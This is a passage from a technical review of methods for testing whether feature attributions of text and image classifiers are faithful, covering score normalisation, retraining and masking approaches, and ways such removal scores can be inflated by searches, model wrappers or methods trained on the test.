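Even after normalisation, irrelevant tokens make it hard to tell whether an attribution ranks the relevant tokens in the right order. In the first linear model, a ranking that reverses the order of the four inputs gets a normalised score of 0. With the 96 extra tokens, a ranking that puts the four relevant tokens first but in reverse order gets 0.99. For long texts, a high normalised score mostly shows that the attribution separated relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Checking the order of the relevant tokens still requires a short-range score.

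Real texts only partly fit this pattern. The sufficiency ranking of models still changed considerably on the longer Yelp reviews, which have a median length of 52 words.

### Cheaper forms of normalisation

Some researchers avoid the search by rescaling each curve to run from 1 to 0, as Yuan and colleagues did for vision-language models. This is equivalent to dividing AOPC by the total drop, and it needs at most one extra model run. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans, and describes the rescaling as similar in spirit to NAOPC.

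Endpoint rescaling corrects for differences in the total drop, but not for the differences between the four small models. Their outputs all fall from 1 to 0, so rescaling leaves their scores unchanged. Rescaling can also produce scores above 1. In the six-word film review, the probability falls to 0.17 before rising to 0.50, so dividing the AOPC of 0.62 by the total drop of 0.40 gives 1.55. If the fully masked text gets a higher probability than the original, the total drop is negative and rescaling reverses the ranking. Normalising with the limits from an exact search avoids both problems.

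Endpoint rescaling can change a result completely. Brioso and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a scan into units on eight test scans. The table shows AOPC for a score that tracks false positives.

| Units removed | Raw AOPC | Rescaled AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 0.00086 | 0.53 |
| Whole organs | 0.00045 | 0.71 |
| Blocks divided along organ boundaries | 0.00031 | 0.82 |

Rescaling reverses the order of the scores. This may be partly because the three tests end with different images, since the regular blocks include background and the organ-based units do not. Brioso and colleagues warn that even after rescaling, comparisons between types of unit are not entirely fair. For example, a regular block may contain part of the structure the network is supposed to outline, so removing it causes a large drop without revealing much about the surrounding evidence.

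A still simpler option is to correct only for the model's confidence in its original prediction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite their earlier work as an example of this in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. This correction would not separate the four small models either, since they all start with a confidence of 1.0.

Endpoint rescaling may be a reasonable substitute for a full search on long texts, where the search takes the most compute, if few tokens matter and the total drop is large. An experimenter could check this by running beam search on a small sample.

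### Why one model can still score lower

Large differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDb. All the other attribution methods also did substantially worse on RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, particularly the assumption that tokens act independently, but they did not examine the models' internals to check.

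Later work gives some support to the idea that interactions matter. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that attention can behave like an OR gate in language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In their example, attention gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output remains 1. Blocking both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

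They call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They also prove that it makes the gradient for an influential attention score very small, so gradient-based attributions can underestimate what matters. Their experiments altered attention scores inside the model rather than removing input tokens. The results make it plausible that real models have OR-like limits, but they don't show that self-repair explains the gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

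Part of such a gap may also come from the normalised scale itself, which has the same endpoints for every model but not the same score for a random ranking. Random rankings have an average AOPC of 0.42 in the OR model and 0.83 in the AND model, which become 0.33 and 0.67 after normalisation. In any linear model the normalised average is 0.50. A normalised score of 0.50 is therefore better than chance for the OR model and worse than chance for the AND model. None of the eight methods in the experiments was a random ranking, so we can't tell how far 0.75 and 0.44 are above chance.

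A single attribution may also be unable to reach both limits. In the OR model, the best comprehensiveness requires ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. Reversing that ranking gives a sufficiency of 0.40, although the lowest reachable value is 0.325. An attribution that reaches 0.325 can have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425, below the limit of 0.60. A score short of the limit is therefore weak evidence against an attribution when tokens interact. Cai and colleagues also cite the criticism that removal orders chosen to maximise the change in a prediction can fail to describe how the model behaves. The upper limit comes from such an order.

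The replacement value can also distort normalised scores. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close together, as they would be if the removal order hardly mattered. Edin and colleagues suspect that the replacement, an end-of-text token, disrupts the model wherever it appears in the middle of a sentence.

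## Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

A model's output may fall after a token is removed because the token carried evidence for the prediction, or because the altered input is so unlike the training data that the model responds to it arbitrarily. A perturbation curve combines the two effects. Researchers have tried to separate them by retraining the model, disguising the gaps left by removed tokens, training on incomplete inputs and rewriting the text, but each method also changes what the test measures.

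### A drop caused by the mask itself

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting was brilliant" a logit of 2.2 for "positive". The word "brilliant" contributes 1.6, "acting" contributes 0.6, and the other two words contribute nothing. The classifier never saw a mask token while learning the task, and each mask itself lowers the logit by 1.

| Word masked | Probability of "positive" if the mask had no effect | Probability in the test |
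|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| was | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| acting | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| brilliant | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Masking "was" lowers the probability by 0.13, although the word carries no evidence. A random control would reveal this problem. The words are still ranked correctly by importance here because every mask has the same side effect. But if a mask at the start of a sentence lowered the logit by 3, masking "The" would give a probability of 0.31, and "The" would seem more important than "brilliant".

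Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and then masks the word, leaving a lone mask token whatever the word was. No training example has that input, so the model's output depends largely on its initial weights and training settings, as does every score calculated from that output.

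Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce an image model's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

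### Retraining after removal

Hooker's group turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered dataset, five times.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better attribution.

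On all three photograph collections, the popular methods plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking, and mostly did worse. These simple methods had seemed to work when tested without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, did far better than random.

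Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. This matters most when the input contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier relies only on the first of two phrases that praise a film. A correct attribution ranks that phrase first, but once the phrase is removed, a new classifier can learn from the second one. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker's group expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy was removed, which is why they test several levels of removal.

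Their test on artificial data suggests a deeper problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, the order in which the worst possible attribution would rank them. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR.

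But all 16 features also shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use an uninformative feature to cancel it. If $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise, then $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. Removing $x_2$ makes the model's predictions worse, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, so ROAR treats the other 12 as unimportant. They are unimportant for predicting the label, but the original model generally did use them. Because ROAR measures the information in the data, it doesn't test whether an attribution is faithful to a particular model.

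### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the position of the masked areas. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Masking the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest covers the object in grey, and the new network can read the answer from the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution fails the test.

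*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* expresses this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information the mask would add to what the altered image already provides. A flat grey filling shows exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and subtracts nothing from the second.

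In practice, the masks leaked a lot of information about the class. A network trained only on masks from one attribution method, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The paper's remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages. The table shows rank correlations between the orderings of eight attribution methods.

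| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Interpolated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining barely changed the ranking once the pixels were interpolated, so ROAD skips retraining. This reduced the time needed to evaluate one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

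Leakage doesn't easily explain the second row of the table. A classifier that wasn't trained on masked images could not have learned which mask shapes go with which class, although it might recognise an outline. Yet agreement between MoRF and LeRF improved almost as much without retraining as with it. Much of the gain probably comes from making the images less strange to the classifier. That is a good reason to use the filling, but it isn't the paper's main argument. Agreement between the two tests also doesn't show that either ranks the methods correctly.

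### Blurred attributions score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its score, where lower accuracy after removal counts as better. They smoothed maps from several methods, along with control maps, on three image datasets, without using the network or the image again. Gaussian blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods lowered it in 74 and 76, respectively.

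The argument rests on the data processing inequality, which implies that a map computed only from another map cannot contain more information about the network than the original. A better score is therefore not evidence that an attribution is more informative. The improvement may still be real, because blurring can average out noise and produce a more accurate ranking from the same information, as averaging repeated measurements does.

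A simpler experiment in the same paper answers the question better. Song and colleagues compared two random controls on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same area. Neither used any information about the network to choose which pixels to remove.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
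|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

An attribution that selects compact areas therefore has a large advantage under ROAR, whether or not they are the right ones. ROAD's filling probably contributes to the same bias, because it restores a missing pixel with intact neighbours to nearly its original value. A fair control for a compact attribution is an equally compact random ranking. Song's group tested only images, so it is unclear how far the bias extends to text.

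### Training the model on incomplete inputs

ROAR trains a new network for each attribution method and each level of removal. Hase and colleagues instead train one model to handle incomplete inputs, then explain and test that same model. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The tokens are chosen at random, so the gaps cannot reveal the class. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

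The training greatly changed the scores. The table gives sufficiency scores on SNLI in percentage points, and lower scores are better. The first three methods search for a small set of tokens that preserves the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Search | 6.91 | 28.00 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Gradient Search | 17.55 | 33.98 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
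| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

LIME moves from fourth place to first, although its lead over Taylor Search is within the margin of error. Hase's group suggest that it is easier to find a set of tokens that drives the model's confidence to 0 or 1 when incomplete inputs are unfamiliar to the model. This fits the results, since the search methods lost the most. But the two columns describe different models, and the second model may also process intact text differently.

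They measured unfamiliarity by how far accuracy fell when different operators removed the same random tokens. In ordinary models, accuracy fell least with blocking attention and using the mask token. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words often left accuracy more than ten points lower than the best operator did. Sentences with substituted words look the most like real text, so the loss probably came from changed meaning rather than unfamiliarity. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity.

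### Masked fine-tuning

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) develops the same idea further and adds a check that it worked. RoBERTa learns to fill in masked words during pretraining, but with only a small share of each text masked, and fine-tuning for another task may undo what it learned about the mask token. Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.

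A model that minimises its errors on masked texts should learn to treat masks as missing words and predict how likely each label is given the words that remain. With every word masked, the best prediction is the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that on fully masked texts, a clear sign that they were not treating the masks simply as missing words. Models with masked fine-tuning matched the most-common-class baseline and lost no accuracy on intact texts, averaged over 16 datasets. They sometimes needed about twice as many training epochs.

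To check for unfamiliar input, Madsen and colleagues recorded the model's internal values after each normalisation layer for randomly masked validation texts. They then masked test texts according to each attribution, calculated how unusual the resulting values were, and combined the results into a p-value. Testing each attribution separately matters because a text without its most important words may differ greatly from one with random gaps. At the 5% level, the masked texts consistently passed only after masked fine-tuning. A pass doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, since the test may miss a difference. The test flagged a few datasets at 100% masking, probably because it had very few fully masked examples for comparison.

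The faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, such as 10% at a time, and recomputes the attribution after each step so that an important word isn't missed because other words provide the same evidence. An attribution counts as faithful if accuracy, or the dataset's usual performance measure, falls below its level under random masking. The score is the area between the performance curves for the two kinds of masking. On one dataset, a beam search for the most damaging masking order scored 56.4%, leave-one-out 51.6%, Integrated Gradients 31.8% and Gradient × Input 3.7%. On another, the first three scored between 40.2% and 41.1%, and Gradient × Input scored 19.7%.

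Those figures are for signed attributions, which distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. When leave-one-out used only the size of each effect, its score on the first dataset fell from 51.6% to 16.6%. Part of the difference arises because a signed attribution can leave behind only the words that favour the wrong answer, which pushes performance below that for a fully masked text.

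Leave-one-out and beam search also mask tokens to compute their scores, so they have the usual advantage in a test that masks tokens. Because the attribution changes after every step, the test score applies to a series of attributions rather than the single list of scores that a user would see. The bigger limitation in practice is that masked fine-tuning gives trustworthy tests only for models trained this way, so it can't show whether an explanation of an existing model trained without it is faithful.

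F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a compromise for existing models. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and uses the copy to test explanations of the original. The test removes only a random part of the features an explanation selects, to keep the altered input similar to the fine-tuning inputs. The random masks avoid ROAR's leak, and one copy serves every attribution method. But the copy is still a different model, and some of the selected evidence stays in the input.

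### Leaving out image patches

Jain and colleagues named the image version of this problem "missingness bias" in 2022. They found that blacking out parts of a photograph can shift a convolutional network's predictions towards unrelated classes, even when the hidden parts did not matter to the original prediction. A vision transformer can leave out those patches instead, which changes its predictions much less. Leaving out patches requires no retraining, so the test can be run on the same model that people want to explain.

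Blocking attention to patches, as in Poolpol and colleagues' breast-scan test, has much the same effect as dropping them. Either approach avoids filling the gaps with unfamiliar content, but a model that always received 196 patches in training may still respond oddly to 20. An experimenter can check for this by dropping random patches and seeing whether accuracy falls gradually.

### Rewriting the text instead

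Chat models are harder to retrain, and they rarely see mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead replace the words that an attribution ranks highest with fluent text. They fine-tune a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that it fits a given label. The test masks the top-ranked 10% of tokens, and the editor fills them in to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10% of the tokens, up to 50%. An attribution is better if fewer tokens have to change to flip the prediction.

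An altered text was flagged as unfamiliar if the tested model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of altered film-review sentences flagged when tokens were ranked by gradient size.

| Operation on the top-ranked tokens | Gemma-2B fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with Pythia-1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
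| Rewriting with GPT-J | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, rewriting clearly produced more natural text than masking. The ranking of attribution methods was consistent across editors, while the other operators gave conflicting rankings.

The low figures for the fine-tuned model may understate how often its inputs were unfamiliar. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual style, so the check may have missed strange inputs. The 80.9% for blocked attention may be too high, because words become harder to predict when a model loses helpful context, and the check can count that lost information as unfamiliar input.

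Rewriting also introduces new evidence. If the editor changes "brilliant" to "dreadful", the prediction flips partly because of the new word. It might also flip if the editor changed "was" to "wasn't", although "was" carried no evidence. The test therefore measures where a change of wording can reverse the prediction, which is related to importance but not the same. The differences between methods were fairly small. With one editor, flipping the fine-tuned model's prediction required changing 33.4% of tokens when the best gradient method selected them, compared with 44.6% for random selection and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. On news topics with the instruction-tuned model, no attribution method consistently beat random selection.

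Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use natural text instead of altered inputs. They give a multilingual model an English text and its translation, match the words, and measure how well the two attributions agree. However, a method can be consistent without being faithful. The second-highest correlation, 0.70, came from a method that uses the size of a layer's activations and gives the same scores whichever output it is supposed to explain. Occlusion, which measures each word's effect directly, reached only 0.15 to 0.20.

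Another option is to make the changes very small. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attribution method that adds noise to one token's vector at a time, at a level low enough to keep the model's prediction the same. This may make the attribution more reliable, but it does not solve the problem for evaluation. *Noiser* still evaluates the method with Zhao and Aletras's soft measures, which set parts of token vectors to zero.

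### Attributions that hold only for trained changes

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that includes familiarity. An attribution must predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance, and the change must belong to a family of changes included in the model's training. Under the second condition, called validity, a mask-based attribution of an ordinary chat model cannot count as faithful, however well it predicts the model's response to masks.

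The researchers work for Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. The model learns by reconstructing text in which a random share of the tokens is masked, so masks are familiar input from pretraining onwards. The researchers report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

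An experimenter can check the validity condition against the training procedure before running any test. But meeting the condition does not ensure that the test inputs are familiar to the model, because training with random masks covers every combination of missing words only in principle. A test removes the most important words together, and that combination may be rare in training. The statistical check on masked fine-tuning therefore examined each attribution separately.

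The first condition also needs care. Steerling's input attribution scores each token by how much the output logit drops when a mask replaces that token, so by definition it perfectly predicts the effect of masking one token. It may not predict the effect of masking several, because tokens can stand in for one another, as in the earlier OR model. Detecting this requires a test that removes several tokens together.

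### Odd responses are still behaviour

One can reasonably argue for ignoring this problem. Hase and colleagues point out that the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because the experimenter changed the input and the output changed. A model trained differently might respond differently, but it would be a different model. A sensitivity to masks that comes from the random seed is as much a property of this model as anything it learned from data.

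Hase's group reject tests on unfamiliar inputs because people who read that a word was important expect the explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence, not how it happens to react to a mask. They call explanations that depend on that reaction socially misaligned.

Which side is right depends on the claim. In the first example, masking the word lowers the classifier's probability by 0.13, which is useful to know if people will give the classifier redacted documents. But it doesn't follow that the model based its verdict on that word. The opposing view therefore justifies the measurement but not the usual conclusion from it, and published comparisons of attribution methods are nearly always meant to show what a model based its verdict on.

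Repeating the test with several removal operators on the same model can help separate the two effects. If masking, deletion and blocked attention all cause a large drop for "brilliant", but only masking causes one for "was", the drop for "was" is probably a reaction to the mask. Training the same model with several random seeds can also help, although the resulting models may rely on different evidence.

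### Hidden-state distance

These studies scored attributions by accuracy, probabilities, changes of label or agreement between attributions, not by hidden-state distance. Masked fine-tuning comes closest because it includes a check of internal states, but that check is used only to tell whether an input is familiar.

HS-MSE would be hard to use with ROAR. Two networks that start from different random weights can represent the same information in different coordinates, so the distance between hidden states in the original and retrained networks means very little. Masked fine-tuning avoids this problem because the same model processes both the intact and the masked text.

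Even there, the masks might affect HS-MSE without affecting the output. A model trained on incomplete texts may encode the number of missing words in its hidden state. Suppose one number in a two-number hidden state holds the evidence and the other counts masks. Masking "was" then moves the state from (2.2, 0) to (2.2, 1), which gives an HS-MSE of 0.5 although the evidence and the output stay the same. In this simple case, the count adds the same amount to every removal order at a given step, so subtracting the curve for random removal would eliminate it. In a real transformer, the evidence and the count may not be so cleanly separated. Running HS-MSE and output tests on the same model, with and without masked fine-tuning, would show how much of the measured distance comes from unfamiliar input.

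## Whether a good score shows that an attribution is faithful

A good removal score shows that removing tokens in order of their attribution scores changes the output quickly. The score directly tests an attribution read as a claim about the effect of removing tokens. But most people read an attribution as a claim about what the model relied on when it processed the intact input, and the score is only indirect evidence for that. Researchers have raised removal scores by searching for high-scoring removal orders, altering the model, and training attribution methods on the test itself, and not all of these make the explanation more accurate.

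### Methods that share the test's definition of importance

In a removal test, a token counts as important if removing it changes the output. Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, computes its scores the same way, so the test favors it. Ju and colleagues point out that when a test deletes a single token, the AOPC for that token is its leave-one-out score. They conclude that removal tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, rather than how faithful either one is.

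This fits the results of their BERT experiment, where leave-one-out ranked first when the test deleted words and Marg ranked first when the test substituted them. HEDGE, which scores a span of text by padding the rest of the sentence, ranked first only when the test padded the unimportant words.

Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that occlusion does best on two simple measures. The first is the correlation between attribution scores and the drops from removing each token alone. Occlusion always gets a perfect 1, because its scores are those drops. The second is how well a method finds a single token whose removal flips the prediction.

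The proof about flips works only for two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one token changes them to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and removing a second token instead changes them to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks the first token higher because removing it lowers the predicted class's probability more, but only removing the second flips the prediction.

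An attribution method that perturbs tokens in the same way as the test isn't guaranteed the top score when the test removes many tokens, because scores for single tokens don't capture interactions between tokens. In the experiment below, occlusion did worse than three other methods on comprehensiveness.

### Searching for the highest-scoring order

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the tokens, so one can search for the best order directly, using the kind of beam search that Edin and colleagues used to find the limits of AOPC. This works because each measure is a sum over steps, and each step depends only on which tokens have been ranked so far, not on their order.

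Zhou and Shah searched for the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They used a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and a beam width of 100.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
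| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

SHAP estimates each word's average effect over many combinations of the other words. Beam search beat every established method on both measures, and a beam of 10 did nearly as well as one of 100. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who defines a good explanation by these measures would use LIME instead of the search.

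They report little sign that the search finds orders that score well only because of quirks in the measure or the model. The search also did well on average on other measures, and it was competitive in tests where the important words were known. Those tests are the better evidence, since most of the other measures also delete words and would share any quirk of deletion.

The same search would work for hidden-state distance, because the area under an HS-MSE curve is also a sum over steps. It would find the order that moves the final hidden state most, even if most of that movement doesn't affect the output.

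Zhou and Shah also note the converse, that for any attribution method someone can define a measure that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own scores. Ranking first therefore means little without an independent reason to trust the measure.

### Raising the score by changing the model

A developer who controls the model can raise the score and leave the explanations alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this with a wrapper around a BERT classifier. A second BERT model learns to recognise whether a text is intact, contains only the words an explanation selected, or lacks those words. The wrapper then chooses the output:

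1. If the text is intact, it returns the original classifier's answer.
2. If only the selected words remain, it returns a probability of 1 for the class they came from.
3. If the selected words are missing, it returns 0 for that class.

In their example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the selected words, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the wrapper, the probability without those words falls to 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7.

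The table shows comprehensiveness on two datasets when each explanation selects the top 10% of tokens.

| Method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Classification performance on intact texts stayed exactly the same. Random explanations of the wrapped model scored higher than LIME explanations of the original. (The random rows are identical on the two datasets, for sufficiency as well, so one is probably a copying error. The comparison with LIME holds whichever dataset they belong to.)

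The wrapped model does respond to missing words in this way, so its scores accurately describe its behaviour on altered texts, but they are useless as evidence of how it classifies real reviews. This matters most when a company supplies both the model and the explanations, because it can train the wrapper to favour its preferred attribution method. It matters less when methods are compared on an untampered public model, where all of them are tested against the same responses.

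Hsia and colleagues also achieved the best possible scores on EVAL-X with two simple encoding schemes, although EVAL-X was designed to catch such schemes. In an encoding scheme, a system that selects words and then classifies them uses the selection to encode its answer, for instance by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X gives the selected words to a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, and checks whether that model can predict the label.

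### Attribution methods trained on the test

Some recent methods train directly on the removal score. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network, AHA, to produce attribution maps for an image classifier, using the Deletion area minus the Insertion area as the loss. A strict ranking changes in jumps, which would prevent training by gradients, so AHA uses a soft ranking in which a region can be partly in the top group. AHA can also take a few extra training steps on the image it is explaining.

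The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. The last column comes from a different test and gives the average percentage drop in the output when the image is multiplied by the attribution map.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Drop after multiplying by the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 15.9 |
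| AHA with three extra steps | 0.649 | 0.121 | 12.5 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 11.2 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 48.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.554 | 0.186 | 22.9 |

With the extra steps, AHA came first on insertion and deletion, as expected, since it optimises both. TIS was slightly better on the multiplication test. MDA also optimises insertion and deletion, separately for each image, but it did far worse than Integrated Gradients on the multiplication test. On a second classifier, ViT-B/32, AHA with the extra steps led that test. Schinagl and colleagues report further gains on other measures, including agreement with object outlines, though that agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

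Their training procedure includes restrictions that would be unnecessary if the highest-scoring map were always the best explanation. They ranked square regions instead of single pixels, partly because an explainer trained on pixels could exploit fine patterns that target weaknesses in the classifier. They also varied the grid and penalised isolated peaks. They describe Deletion and Insertion as proxies that depend on the replacement value.

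Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, apply the same idea mainly to components inside language models, such as attention heads. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and gives the others the values they would have on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Over many steps, it learns scores $S$ that minimise the average loss over all sizes:

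$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_k\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\text{model with only the top } k \text{ components intact}\right)\right]$$

Averaging over sizes essentially gives the area under a perturbation curve. On a public benchmark for locating important components, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up averaged 1.95.

That benchmark measures how strongly the reduced model favours the original answer over the contrasting one, on a scale where the intact model scores 1. Sets of components that reproduced the intact model at every size would therefore have an area of about 1. A score of 5.6 means the reduced models favoured the original answer much more strongly than the intact model does. They may contain the components that support the answer and leave out those that oppose it. Identifying the supporting components is useful, but the reduced models don't accurately reproduce the intact model's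 behaviour. Arora and colleagues recognise that the score has no upper limit and add a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model still favours the original answer.

### When the score is a legitimate target

Arora and colleagues defend direct optimisation with a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem applies to attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. These methods can do no better than guessing at how a model would respond to changes in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend optimising for the task itself, and Arora and colleagues present their method as an example of this.

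This is a strong defence when the test and the task are the same. Suppose a hospital wants to know which few words to redact from a record so that a model cannot infer a diagnosis. A search for the most damaging removals, using the hospital's own redaction marks, would find those words better than any gradient can. Even if the search found an odd combination of words, redacting them would still prevent the inference.

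The defence is weaker when someone wants to know why the model made its original prediction. A higher score may then reflect an unusual response to the altered inputs, which a search can exploit. Optimising with one removal operator and evaluating with another should expose an order that depends on the effect of a particular mask. If optimisation produces a highest-scoring explanation that is plainly wrong, the measure needs to change.

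### Score sizes and oversized masks

Standard removal tests use only the ranking, so they cannot detect errors in the size of the scores. In the six-word review, adding 0.30 to every score produces the following values:

| Word | Original score | Score plus 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| acting | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| but | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| plot | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| dull | −0.30 | 0.00 |

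The order is the same, so the AOPC is still 0.62. But the new scores suggest that "a" matters 39% as much as "brilliant", up from 2%, and that "dull" has no effect.

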